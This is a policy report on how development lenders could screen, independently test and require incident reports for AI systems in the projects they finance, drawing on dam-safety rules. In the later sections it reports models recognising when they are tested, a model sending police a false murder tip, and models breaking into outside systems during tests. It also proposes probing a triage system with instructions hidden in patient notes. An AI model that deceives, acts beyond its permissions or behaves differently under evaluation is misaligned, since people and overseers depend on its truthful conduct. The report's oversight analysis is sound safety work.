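Pearson's criticisms also apply to digital harm. EBRD does not commit to helping pay for remedy when it has contributed to harm, and it does not specifically require clients to tell people that its accountability mechanism exists.

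### The May 2026 briefing note

EBRD's briefing note *Digital risks* (2026) explains to clients how to meet the policy. According to its disclaimer, the note creates no new obligations, and the policy prevails wherever the two conflict.

EBRD suggests that clients list every digital technology they use, plan or develop, and work out which risks are relevant. They should then use ten screening questions to identify the high risks. For most of these, EBRD describes the management system it would typically expect.

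| Subject of the screening question | What EBRD expects if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Large volumes of sensitive personal data | A privacy management system that follows EU data protection law or an equivalent |
| Children's data or services for children | Risk assessment, age-appropriate design and complaint handling |
| Telecoms or digital infrastructure that a state could misuse for surveillance, censorship or shutdowns | Approval rules, logs, audits and transparency reports |
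| Large volumes of worker data, or digital management of workers | Limits on monitoring, and consultation with workers' representatives where applicable |
| Digital systems in critical infrastructure | Information security and cybersecurity systems that follow international standards |
| Digital systems in essential services | Information security, and plans for keeping the service running |
| High-risk AI | An AI management system aligned with ISO 42001 and, where it applies, the EU AI Act |
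| Content that users create | Moderation, complaint handling and transparency reports |
| Platform workers, such as delivery riders | Lawful self-employment and clear terms |
| Development of technology linked to any of the above | No separate system listed |

All clients, whatever their answers, should have an information security system and a data protection policy.

If the Georgian bank borrowed from EBRD and used AI to decide which customers get loans, it would answer yes to the first question because it holds customers' financial records. It would also answer yes to the question about high-risk AI, because EBRD takes its definition from the EU AI Act, which counts credit scoring as high-risk. The note's other examples of high-risk AI are hiring software and AI safety components in critical infrastructure.

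The bank would then need an AI management system aligned with ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations govern their use of AI. EBRD expects such a system to include:

- defined roles and responsibilities
- risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks
- controls on data and models throughout their life
- human oversight
- protection against errors and attacks
- documentation
- monitoring after deployment

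Borrowers at the Georgian bank would have a stronger case than those in Cambodia, where IFC's board found that microlenders' treatment of their customers did not breach IFC policy. EBRD names unfair credit decisions as a risk, but only in guidance.

ISO 42001 sets out how to manage AI but does not set minimum requirements for its results. The bank could give someone responsibility for the model, keep good records and review complaints every month, and still have a model that turned down twice as many women as equally creditworthy men. A well-run system should bring this to the managers' attention, but somebody would still have to decide how large a difference is acceptable. World Bank supervisors had a similar weakness in 2010, when they checked plans instead of results.

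EBRD's clients should be able to show that their systems match the relevant standards, but EBRD does not insist on certification by an outside body. This spares a small company the cost of an audit that would mostly examine its procedures. It also means that EBRD may have to rely on the client's own account, unless it uses its power under the binding policy to require outside experts.

Staff can make the guidance binding through the action plan. If EBRD and the bank agree that the bank will adopt an AI management system by a set date, that promise becomes part of the financing agreement. The note has been in use for only seven months, and its effect will depend on how often staff insist on such promises.

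EBRD gives less guidance to clients that develop AI than to those that use it. It warns that developers generally face greater legal liability but doesn't describe a management system for them. A start-up could work out its duties from the other nine rows if its product fit one of them.

### ADB, the World Bank and IFC

In its identity loans to Nigeria and Ethiopia, the World Bank made data protection a condition of payment or of the loan taking effect, which is stricter than anything in EBRD's note. But conditions tailored to a particular loan depend on staff noticing the risk during appraisal. A general rule like EBRD's also applies to a hospital or railway loan where nobody on the team was thinking about software.

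Staff could also give an AI project a higher risk rating under the World Bank's general criteria, especially in a country without a data protection law.

ADB's commitment to responsible AI is in its strategy, which sets out what the bank wants to promote. Borrowers' duties come from its Environmental and Social Framework, which replaced a 2009 policy in January 2026. A borrower therefore has to address an AI risk only if the framework covers that risk or ADB writes the requirement into the loan.

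The need for rules on digital technologies was clear before ADB replaced its 2009 policy. In a submission on that policy, the International Organizations Clinic (2022) at New York University's law school defined digital technologies to include machine-learning models and algorithms, along with satellites, sensors and chips. It thought that many, and perhaps most, projects financed by multilateral development banks already had a digital dimension.

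IFC's Performance Standards date from 2012, so its current review of them is a chance to add digital risk. Under the timetable IFC updated in September 2026, the preliminary dialogue should end in December 2026 and the public consultation should begin in January 2027, nine months later than first planned. IFC will publish a draft and hold two rounds of consultation on it.

In its overview of the review, IFC promises to address "complex emerging" environmental and social risks but does not list them. Guarini Global, a law and technology programme at New York University, has already published a report on how IFC assesses digital risks. The report covers who benefits from digital transformation and what it changes. IFC has also commissioned a comparison of its standards with those of other development banks.

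EBRD's paragraph 17 would be an obvious model for IFC. If IFC copied it unchanged, clients would have to assess privacy and cybersecurity, but they could still overlook software that works badly or treats some people unfairly. IFC could fix this by also requiring clients to assess harm from how a digital product performs. The wording might eventually apply to loans to governments too, because IFC wants to use the review to explore closer alignment across the World Bank Group.

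### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

EBRD's screening questions are mostly based on people's rights. They help a client notice that it holds children's data, monitors its workers too closely or shuts older people out of a service. Requirements based on a model's capabilities instead address, for example, what a criminal could do with it or whether people could still stop it if it began to act against their wishes. EBRD's note contains no questions about either.

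A hypothetical start-up in Warsaw sells an AI tool for finding security flaws in software. It holds no sensitive personal data, has no customers under 18, employs its staff on ordinary contracts and doesn't run a phone network or a power station. It could reasonably answer no to all ten questions, even though criminals could use the tool to break into hospitals' computer systems. A company whose model designs proteins could probably answer no to all ten as well, even if its model could help someone develop a biological weapon.

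The binding policy is broader than the note in this respect, because it requires the client's assessment to cover "unplanned but predictable activities enabled by the project", including those that occur later or somewhere else. For a road, this could mean loggers and settlers who arrive after the paving is finished, as they did at Polonoroeste. Criminal use of a hacking tool is about as predictable. EBRD could rely on this clause without changing its policy, but its staff and clients would have to think of it themselves, because the screening questions don't point them to it.

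Some of the measures EBRD expects for high-risk AI would also help keep a system under control. Suppose a ministry uses an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, to update its benefits register. If an official has to approve each change, an agent that makes mistakes or departs from its instructions can do less damage. But the client needs these measures only if the law treats that use as high-risk. An equally capable agent that manages the ministry's office supplies might not be classed as high-risk, although it could have access to the same computers.

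Human oversight also works only if the system doesn't evade it. Specialists who study loss of control therefore test whether a model hides what it is doing or works around restrictions. A client could follow everything in EBRD's note without running such tests or asking the developer for their results.

EBRD could base questions about capability on the EU AI Act, which has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The code of practice for those rules lists loss of control as one such risk. EBRD's screening question uses only the Act's list of high-risk uses, which classifies systems by purpose rather than capability.

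The other terms described above have the same gap. The AI questions in the Digital Rights Check are about human rights, and IFC's appraisals of data centres do not cover the models that tenants might train or run. Loan agreements with companies are often confidential, so some lenders may have asked for more without disclosing it.

Lenders have good reasons to concentrate on rights. Most of their digital financing goes to cables, data centres and government systems, where people are much more likely to be harmed by a data leak or a wrong decision than by a biological weapon. Lenders also lack the staff to judge whether a model is dangerous, and a long list of remote risks could encourage clients to treat compliance as a formality.

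These reasons are weaker when a borrower's system depends on a frontier developer's model. A ministry that hires a local firm to build a chatbot may use one of the world's most capable models without the lender knowing. EBRD could deal with this by adding two questions to its list: which model the system relies on, and what that model could do if someone misused it or it exceeded its permissions. A client whose chatbot only answers questions about bus passes could reply in a few lines, while one that had given the same model access to its payment system would have more to explain.

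## Could a lender require independent evaluation before it pays?

Governments that build large dams with World Bank money must have independent experts review the project from the first surveys until the reservoir is full. A lender could write a similar rule for an AI system and withhold money until the system passed its tests. This looks feasible for a system that a clinic or ministry uses, but a lender would probably have to settle for the developer's existing test results on the general-purpose model underneath.

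### The World Bank's dam panels

World Bank (2022) sets out the rules in an annex to its standard on community health and safety. They apply to all new dams at least 15 metres high, and to dams of 5 to 15 metres that hold more than 3 million cubic metres. They also cover smaller dams that could be dangerous, for instance because they hold toxic material, stand in an earthquake zone or could do serious damage downstream. Tailings dams, which hold mining waste, are covered too. According to a World Bank blog post, the Bank had already extended its earlier dam policy to them.

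The government appoints and pays a panel of at least three experts. The World Bank's guidance note *Community Health and Safety* (2020) explains that the Bank can object to any of the government's choices and that members must be independent of the project. For the most hazardous dams, members must have recognised international expertise.

The panel starts work as early as possible and reviews the site investigation, design, construction, first filling and start of operations. It also sees the emergency plan, which the government must deliver at least a year before filling begins. After each meeting, the members sign a written report with their recommendations. The government sends a copy to the Bank, which normally has an observer at the meetings. According to World Bank training slides, the panel works until a review of how the dam performed after its first filling. If there were no significant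 problems, the government may disband the panel with the Bank's agreement.

The panel can only advise. The annex does not stop a government from filling a reservoir against the panel's advice or make payment depend on the panel's approval. To enforce the advice, the Bank would have to use its other powers under the loan agreement. At Upper Trishuli-1 in Nepal, the lenders' experts recommended a new risk assessment and nobody carried it out. An AI clause would work better if it tied payment to the test result, as the Bank did with Nigeria's enrolment software.

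The same standard is much less strict about software. A borrower that provides a service to communities needs only "appropriate quality management systems" to limit the risks to health and safety. EBRD interprets its own health and safety rules as covering the continual evaluation of digital products throughout their life, but it does not require an outside body to certify a client's system for managing high-risk AI. Lenders that want independent testing would therefore have to require it in each loan or in their policies.

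A lender that required independent evaluation would need to decide which AI systems the requirement covered. The Bank's approach to small dams, which depends on what would happen if the dam failed, would be easier to copy than a height threshold, because AI systems have no comparable measure of danger. Under that approach, the requirement would cover a system that decides how quickly sick people see a doctor, but not one that answers questions about clinic opening hours.

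### Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019, a tailings dam owned by Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had vouched for the dam four months earlier, according to Mining Weekly's *TÜV SÜD pulls out of dam safety checks after Brazil disaster*.

In their 2018 report, the inspectors included pictures of cracked drainage channels and recommended new instruments to detect tiny movements in the soil (Insurance Journal, 2019). They still concluded that the dam met the minimum legal requirements for stability.

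Experts had also disagreed about how to test the dam. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho foi causada por uma normalização* describes the findings of a commission that Vale's board set up to investigate the collapse. In 2010 an auditor recommended a study of liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly flows like a liquid. Engineers did not do the study until 2014, and they used data from 2005 that left out two later expansions of the dam. Another study in 2016 also had unfavourable results. Experts then argued over two methods, one that indicated an imminent risk of failure and one that indicated the dam was stable, and the dam got its certificate.

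Brazilian prosecutors alleged that Vale executives had pressed a TÜV SÜD engineer to sign "or risk losing the contract", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale German auditing firm*. TÜV SÜD declined to comment on the allegation, but said separately that the declaration of stability described the dam's condition when Vale received the document. Its chief executive added that nobody knew what had happened at the site afterwards, such as blasting or heavy machinery operating nearby. By the company's own account, a certificate could therefore be out of date within four months.

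Investors had relied on such certificates. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2022), alleged that Vale had manipulated safety audits since 2016 and assured investors that all its dams had stability certificates, while raising more than $1 billion in US debt markets. The SEC's *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges* (2023) announced that Vale had agreed to pay that sum to settle the case. Vale neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, and the SEC did not contest Vale's request to dismiss the intentional fraud claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Vale to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle SEC Suit* (2023). The inspectors' role is still in dispute. *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026) reported on 1 December that the engineers who certified the dam would give evidence in Munich.

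### The 2020 tailings standard

After the collapse, the Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's national pension funds led a group of investors that asked mining companies for details of their tailings dams. The Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, then worked with the UN Environment Programme and the International Council on Mining and Metals, an industry body, on a common standard. They launched the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020.

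The standard has five classes of dam, based on the harm a collapse would cause. For dams in the top two classes, the mining company must appoint an independent review board, and outside specialists must review the dam's safety at least every five years. The same contractor cannot do two of these reviews in a row. Reviewers must confirm in writing that they follow good practice for avoiding conflicts of interest.

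Each dam also has an engineer of record, who confirms that its design and construction are sound. A senior executive must choose this engineer, and procurement staff can only advise, which makes the cheapest or most agreeable bidder less likely to win. Companies must also protect employees and contractors who report problems.

These rules make it harder for a company to pressure a single engineer, because others also review the dam. But the company still selects and pays them all. The standard is also voluntary unless an investor, regulator or industry body requires it.

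Private banks that follow the Equator Principles, a voluntary code for project finance, avoid part of this problem by having independent consultants examine projects on the lenders' behalf. The Equator Principles Association's *Guidance Note on the Selection and Scope of Work* (2022) covers the consultants' work before the financing is final and during later monitoring. A consultant who works for the lender has less to fear from the borrower, though a lender eager to close the deal can also pressure the consultant.

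### A loan for AI triage

Suppose a health ministry borrows $100 million. It plans to spend $88 million on clinics, ambulances and training, and $12 million on an AI triage system for 200 clinics. A nurse enters a patient's symptoms, temperature and pulse, and the system labels the case as emergency, urgent or routine. A foreign vendor built the system on a general-purpose model that it rents from a frontier developer. The $12 million covers $2 million for installation and testing and five annual licences at $2 million each.

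The ministry and the lender name a university's clinical trials unit as the evaluator, with security specialists to help. In plain words, the condition could read:

> 1. The lender will not pay for a licence until the evaluator has tested the version that clinics will use and reported that it passed every test in the schedule. Until then, the ministry will not use the system to decide patients' care outside the trials, even if it pays with its own money.
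> 2. The evaluator receives a fixed fee from the loan, whatever the result. The evaluator must not have worked for the vendor or the model's developer in the past three years. The ministry cannot dismiss the evaluator without the lender's consent.
> 3. The vendor gives the evaluator a private copy for testing, complete logs, and the name and version of every model the system uses. The vendor does not see the test cases in advance.
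> 4. The evaluator sends its report to the ministry and the lender on the same day. The ministry publishes it within 30 days, leaving out patients' data and anything that would help an attacker.
> 5. If the system fails, the vendor may correct it and have it retested once, with new test cases.
> 6. The vendor gives 60 days' notice of any major change, and clinics do not use the new version until it has passed. The evaluator also repeats the tests each year before the next licence payment.

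The condition covers only the licence money. If the whole $100 million depended on the test, a software fault could hold up the clinics, and everyone involved would be under pressure to accept a bad result. Annual licences also let the lender withhold payments in later years, which it could not do if the ministry bought the system outright.

The schedule might contain the following tests. The figures are illustrative, and the ministry's doctors would need to agree on the real ones before anyone saw results. That would prevent a repeat of the argument over methods at Brumadinho.

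| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Silent trial: the system labels 20,000 real visits in 20 clinics, but nurses cannot see the labels | Misses at most 20 of 600 emergencies, and wrongly labels at most 10 percent of other patients as emergencies |
| Separate samples of young children, pregnant women and speakers of each main language | Evidence that the system misses fewer than 5 percent of emergencies in every group |
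| Live trial in 40 clinics, half of them chosen at random to use the system | Nurses with the system do no worse than nurses without it, within a margin set in advance |
| Power cuts, lost connections and missing measurements | The system never labels a patient as routine by default, and staff can return to paper triage within five minutes |
| Attempts to break in or manipulate the labels | No serious flaw remains |

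For the silent trial, two doctors would decide which visits were true emergencies. They would use the medical records and what happened to the patient over the following week, without seeing the system's label. Twenty clinics that each see 50 patients a day would reach 20,000 visits in 20 working days. If 3 percent of these were emergencies, the evaluator would have the 600 it needs.

The limit of 20 misses allows for chance variation. A system with a true miss rate of 5 percent would miss 30 of 600 emergencies on average, and would have only about a 3 percent chance of missing 20 or fewer. A system with a true miss rate of 2 percent would almost always pass. The clause allows only two attempts because, with ten, the system with the 5 percent miss rate would have more than a one in four chance of passing at least once.

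Small groups need their own samples. If one language accounted for 60 of the 600 emergencies, the system would have to catch all 60 before the evaluator could be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 5 percent of that group. The limit on false alarms also matters, because a system that flagged every case as an emergency would never miss one. Even a 10 percent limit is generous, since it would allow 1,940 false alarms in the trial, more than three for every real emergency, and nurses might start to ignore them.

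### Which updates need a new test

Vendors change software all the time, and a full trial after every change would leave clinics using old versions for months. The contract could sort changes by how likely they are to affect patients.

| Change | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| A new underlying model, or a new version of it | Full retest |
| A new language, or a group of patients that the first trial left out | Full retest for that group |
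| New permissions, such as ordering medicines | Full retest, with new tests for the added task |
| Changes to instructions or settings that could alter a label | Short test on 500 unpublished cases |
| Urgent security fixes | Clinics install them at once, and the short test follows within a week |
| Changes to colours or layout | Check that nurses can still read the labels correctly |

A new underlying model would probably cause the most trouble. Developers often let business customers stay on a fixed version for a time but eventually retire it, and the vendor would then have to switch whether or not the clinics were ready. The 60 days' notice would give the evaluator time to repeat the silent trial but probably not the live one, so the vendor would need to start planning well before the old version was retired.

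### Would a pass predict safe use?

Medical AI often does worse in hospitals than its makers expect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested sepsis-warning software from the American company Epic. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the software missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it produced alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Its accuracy was well below what Epic had reported. A lender that accepted a vendor's own figures for a triage system could similarly overestimate its accuracy.

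Conditions in clinics can cause failures that have little to do with the software's medical accuracy. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports that a Google system for detecting eye disease rejected about a fifth of the photographs nurses took in Thai clinics as too poor to assess, partly because of bad lighting. The silent trial should catch problems like this unless the ministry chooses its 20 best clinics, so the evaluator should choose the clinics and include some with old equipment and unreliable power.

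People may also use a good system badly. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people using their usual methods, such as searching online. Those models are now old, and nurses know more medicine than the public. But the researchers found the problem only by testing people and software together, which is the reason for the live trial.

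Another difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested, and might behave better as a result. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. This is less of a concern for the silent trial, because the system receives real patients' details in the usual format and has little to distinguish the trial from ordinary use. The short tests use invented cases, which are easier to recognise, so the evaluator should treat their results with more caution.

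A trial could still miss rare failures. If a particular dangerous error never occurred in 20,000 visits, it could still occur as often as once in about 6,700 visits, at 95 percent confidence. The ministry's 200 clinics see about 3 million patients a year, so that rate would mean about 450 errors a year. No affordable trial could rule out errors this rare, so the ministry would have to look for them once the system was in use.

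### Who could do the tests?

Dam engineering has recognised qualifications and long experience of what makes dams fail, while AI evaluation is a new field. Only a few groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, test the most capable models for dangerous behaviour, and frontier developers and governments already compete for their time. These groups are unlikely to have staff to spare for clinics in a borrowing country.

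The triage tests mostly need doctors, nurses and statisticians, who already run trials of medicines and devices. Many teaching hospitals could run these tests with help from security testers, and local staff would know which languages patients speak and how they describe pain. Their independence may be a bigger worry, because a public university that depends on the government for money could find it hard to fail a minister's favourite project. To address this, the lender could add a foreign partner who must also sign the report.

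The risk of blame could reduce the supply of evaluators further. TÜV SÜD stopped assessing dams after the Brumadinho dam collapse. A university might refuse the triage work if one missed emergency could lead to a lawsuit it couldn't afford. The contract could limit the university's liability for honest mistakes but leave it fully liable for fraud or hiding a conflict of interest.

Suppose the first evaluation costs $400,000 and each of the four annual retests costs $150,000. The total is $1 million, or 1 percent of the loan but about 8 percent of the spending on the triage system. That seems reasonable for software that could delay care for someone having a heart attack. Spending $1 million to evaluate a $500,000 chatbot would be absurd, which is a good reason to copy the Bank's practice of matching requirements to risk.

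### A vendor who has not signed the loan

The vendor has no obligations to the lender, so the ministry has to put the same terms in its own contract. It should include them in the call for bids, before it chooses a vendor and loses its bargaining power. The contract must also make the licence fee due only once the system passes. Otherwise the lender could refuse to pay while the ministry still owed the vendor $2 million.

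The dam rules contain a precedent for this. If a project, such as a new power station, depends on an existing dam for its water, the government must have an independent specialist inspect the dam. If someone else owns the dam, the government must make an agreement with the owner for the inspection and any repairs.

A vendor that wanted the $10 million in licence fees would probably accept most of the clause, but it might resist handing over its logs or holding back updates that its other customers receive at once. Some vendors would raise their prices to cover the risk of failure, and small ones might not be able to wait for payment. As in this example, the ministry could pay for installation on completion and make only the licence fee depend on the tests. If no vendor agreed even then, the ministry would learn before spending anything that none was willing to have the product tested in the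 ministry's clinics.

### The application and the model beneath it

All the tests in the schedule cover the application, meaning the triage system as nurses use it. An evaluation of the underlying model would check for dangerous capabilities and signs that people could lose control of it. A triage system could pass every clinical test while its model had either problem, and one built on a harmless model could still miss half of all heart attacks.

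The ministry can arrange tests of the application because it controls the clinics and is the vendor's customer, but it has no such control over the model. To test properly for dangerous capabilities, evaluators often need specialists in subjects such as virology, a version of the model without the usual safeguards, and records of the model's reasoning. Only the developer can give them access to that version and those records. Evaluators also have to invent most of the situations because nobody can responsibly run a real attack, so a model's ability to recognise tests matters more here than in the clinics.

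The existing dam precedent is less helpful at this level. The Bank's rule covers dams in the borrower's territory, where the government has authority over the owner. The frontier developer is abroad and would receive only part of a $2 million annual licence fee through the vendor, so it would have little reason to open its model to a health ministry's evaluator. It would also make little sense for every ministry to repeat the same tests on a model with millions of other users.

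The dam rules also allow a government to use an earlier safety assessment if the dam already has an effective safety programme and the Bank finds the inspections satisfactory. A lender could plausibly ask for existing assessments of an AI model too. The vendor would name the exact model and supply the developer's published safety report and any outside evaluation, with details of who paid for the evaluation and what access the evaluators had. If the developer had published nothing, the ministry could choose a system that used another model. The lender would need at least one specialist who could judge whether a report was thorough.

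The evaluator can test for some risks from the model through the application. It could hide instructions in a patient's notes and see whether the system followed them. It could also check whether the system tried to open records it had no permission to see, and whether a nurse could switch it off mid-task. These tests don't require the developer's consent, and the security specialists could run them during the silent trial.

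## Could a lender require AI incidents to be reported?

World Bank borrowers already have to tell the Bank about serious accidents, usually within 48 hours of learning of them. A lender could add AI failures to this duty without creating a new procedure. Detecting them would be harder, because software can go wrong for months without anyone noticing, and the supplier often holds the only records that would show it.

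### The 48-hour rule

The duty is part of the commitment plan and applies to any project incident that has, or is likely to have, a significant adverse effect on people or the environment. Examples in the plans include deaths, serious injuries, pollution, dam failure, child labour and discrimination. Because likely effects count, the duty covers some near misses.

Suppose a worker on a Bank-financed road dies when a trench collapses.

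1. The contractor tells the ministry on Tuesday morning, a day after the death. The ministry has until Thursday morning to notify the Bank, because the 48 hours start when the borrower learns of the incident.
2. Bank staff grade the incident as indicative, serious or severe. An indicative incident is small and does no lasting harm, a serious one does significant harm that is costly to reverse, and a severe one does great harm that is probably irreversible. A death is automatically severe.
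3. The ministry arranges a review of the immediate, underlying and root causes. Here they might be an unsupported trench, an untrained foreman and a contract that rewarded speed.
4. The ministry agrees a corrective plan with the Bank and carries it out.

Reporting requirements vary between loans. For one project run by the UN Development Programme, the World Bank asked for a detailed report within ten business days of the first notice and a closure report within 30 days. The agency also had to require prompt notice in its contractors' bidding documents and make sure contractors kept an incident register at every construction site. Nigeria's plan for a renewable energy project requires it to notify the World Bank "no later than 24 hours, but not more than 48 hours" after learning of an accident, which leaves the deadline unclear.

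The Bank keeps a database of deaths and other incidents, but there seems to be no public figure for how many notices arrive on time. The number of incidents that borrowers never report would be even harder to find, because the Bank relies on borrowers for much of its information. Researchers could estimate that number by comparing borrowers' notices with hospital and police records near project sites. Without such data, the 48-hour rule is good evidence that borrowers will accept a short deadline, but not that they meet it.

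### The Yanacocha mercury spill

In 2000, IFC owned 5 percent of the Yanacocha gold mine in northern Peru and had helped finance it with loans. On 2 June that year, a truck left the mine carrying nine flasks of mercury, and one flask leaked about 151 kilograms along 40 kilometres of road through three villages. Residents picked up the mercury by hand, and some may have heated it at home hoping to find gold, which would have released poisonous vapour indoors. Almost 300 people suffered some degree of poisoning, according to IFC (2000).

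CAO's *Investigation into the Mercury Spill of June 2, 2000* (2000), the report of an independent commission, reconstructs what people knew and when.

| June 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 | A villager phones a friend at the mine. Mine staff and others inspect the truck and judge that about three-quarters of a flask, or 150 kilograms, has gone. |
| 5 | A press release gives the loss as 80 kilograms. |
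| 6 | Newmont, the mine's main owner, tells IFC about the spill. |
| 9 | The mine starts paying villagers to return the mercury. |
| 12 | Blood tests show that patients have mercury poisoning. The mine tells IFC that only 80 kilograms leaked. |
| 13 | The mine corrects the figure to 150 kilograms. |

If the World Bank's 48-hour rule had applied, the notice to IFC would have been about a day late. The wrong figure went uncorrected for much longer, although people at the truck had estimated the right one on the first afternoon. The mine also played down the danger. Some officials remembered hearing that "this type of mercury was not dangerous", and the chairman of a congressional committee was ready to reassure the public until the health ministry told him that people were being poisoned. Government officials later said they could have sent help earlier if they had known the full extent of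 the spill.

Nobody can say how many illnesses better information would have prevented. Some villagers kept their mercury, hoping the price would rise, and by the end of June the mine had bought back only 49 kilograms. But local doctors took about a week to realise that the vapour was dangerous to breathe, and an accurate report might have led them to call in specialists sooner.

A deadline can lead to wrong figures if the borrower must report a number before it has one. An incident clause should therefore let the borrower give a range or write "unknown" in its first notice, and require a correction within a day of the borrower learning more.

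In July, IFC (2000) announced that the mine and its owners, including IFC itself, had asked CAO for the inquiry. The commission's experts spent a week in the area and found that the driver was ill and alone, that nobody had labelled the flasks, and that the mine had no emergency plan for mercury spills outside its property. They also found that the amounts of mercury leaving the mine and arriving in Lima had not always matched, and that a supervisor had judged a pallet of mercury unsafe a few weeks before the spill. The mine had no thorough procedure for recording such hazards, so it did not review how it shipped mercury after these near misses.

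The commission never established how the flask came open. The driver gave conflicting accounts, and the truck's GPS tracker apparently wasn't working that day. Software logs could give investigators a much better record than a driver's memory, if someone keeps the logs and gives investigators access to them. But even a good inquiry doesn't guarantee a remedy for the people harmed. Global Issues' *Over Two Decades of Impunity for Environmental and Health Disaster* (2022) describes villagers who had grown poorer since the spill and a company that had never acknowledged how much damage it caused.

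### What AI laws require

Governments have begun writing reporting duties specifically for AI. The table shows where these duties stood in December 2026, along with a voluntary framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Rule | Status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Little effect yet, because the EU has postponed most high-risk rules until December 2027 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | National regulator |
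| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | The same kinds of serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code gives 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety agency in the 24-hour cases |
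| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| OECD common reporting framework | Voluntary | AI incidents | None | Whoever adopts the framework |

All these deadlines are longer than the World Bank's 48 hours, except for the most urgent cases in the EU and California. The American laws cover only frontier developers, and they require reports only for incidents more serious than most failures in a clinic. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so a lender could not simply ask the state for a copy.

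The EU's high-risk rules are closer to what a lender needs. They list emergency triage of patients as a high-risk use, and they will require a hospital that discovers a serious incident to tell the system's supplier. But they protect people in the EU, so a clinic in a borrowing country would get no report unless its contract required one. The OECD framework would be useful for designing the incident report form, since it lists 29 pieces of information about an incident, seven of them mandatory. A ministry that used it could compare its incidents with those in other countries.

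### An incident clause for the triage loan

The 200 clinics in the earlier triage example see about 3 million patients a year. If 3 percent are emergencies and the software misses 2 percent of those, it will miss 1,800 emergencies a year, or about five a day, even though it is working as expected. A duty to report every error within 48 hours would overwhelm the lender with notices, so the clause needs to separate errors that the tests predicted from events that require action.

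| Event | First notice |
|---|---|
| A patient dies or suffers lasting harm, and a wrong label may have contributed | 24 hours |
| The system takes an action that the ministry has not authorised, even if it harms nobody | 24 hours |
| Patients' records leak, or the system fails in several clinics at once | 48 hours |
| The system misses more emergencies than the agreed limit, overall or in one group of patients | 48 hours |
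| A nurse corrects a wrong label before it does any harm | Monthly summary, or 48 hours if the same fault occurs three times in a week |

The clause should cover near misses because they are common enough to reveal a pattern before anyone dies. If nurses keep correcting the software's label for pregnant women with headaches, the ministry can warn all 200 clinics that week. A monthly summary takes little work because the software can record each correction automatically.

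The table includes unauthorised actions because they could be an early sign that people are losing control of the underlying model. A clinic's system that opens records it has no permission to see might do no damage, but regulators and other users of the same model would want to know. Dangerous knowledge, such as an ability to help make a weapon, would probably never show up in triage records, so incident reports can't replace the developer's own tests.

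### When should the clock start?

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by the frontier developer Anthropic, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the police website gave none. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

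Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, Anthropic told the police within 19 days of discovering it.

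A deadline that runs from discovery would therefore leave out most of the delay. If Anthropic had found the tip on 5 October, it would have met a 48-hour deadline despite 79 days of silence. Such a deadline also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. The World Bank's rule and the EU and American laws all have this weakness, because they count from when the company learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened.

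The triage clause could deal with this by requiring the vendor to search its logs each week for unauthorised actions, and the ministry to look each month for patients who died or went to hospital soon after the software labelled them routine. The clock would start when anyone at a clinic, the ministry or the vendor learned of an incident, or on the date of the first check that should have found it, whichever came first. With weekly checks, the clock for the police tip would have started by 25 July and a 48-hour notice would have been due by 27 July, 72 days before the police heard anything.

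The phrase "should have found" would cause arguments, because searches miss things. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models broke into outside systems, but the search left out some relevant transcripts. It found another break-in, from January 2026, only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with the independent evaluator METR (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. The triage system would produce fewer than 60,000 patient records a week, so a thorough check would be much easier. The loan's independent evaluator could settle disputes about what a competent search would have caught.

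The triage clause should cover any action that is not on a list of what the system may do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not ruled out submitting forms. If the clause covered only forbidden actions, a vendor could argue that a similar event was not an incident.

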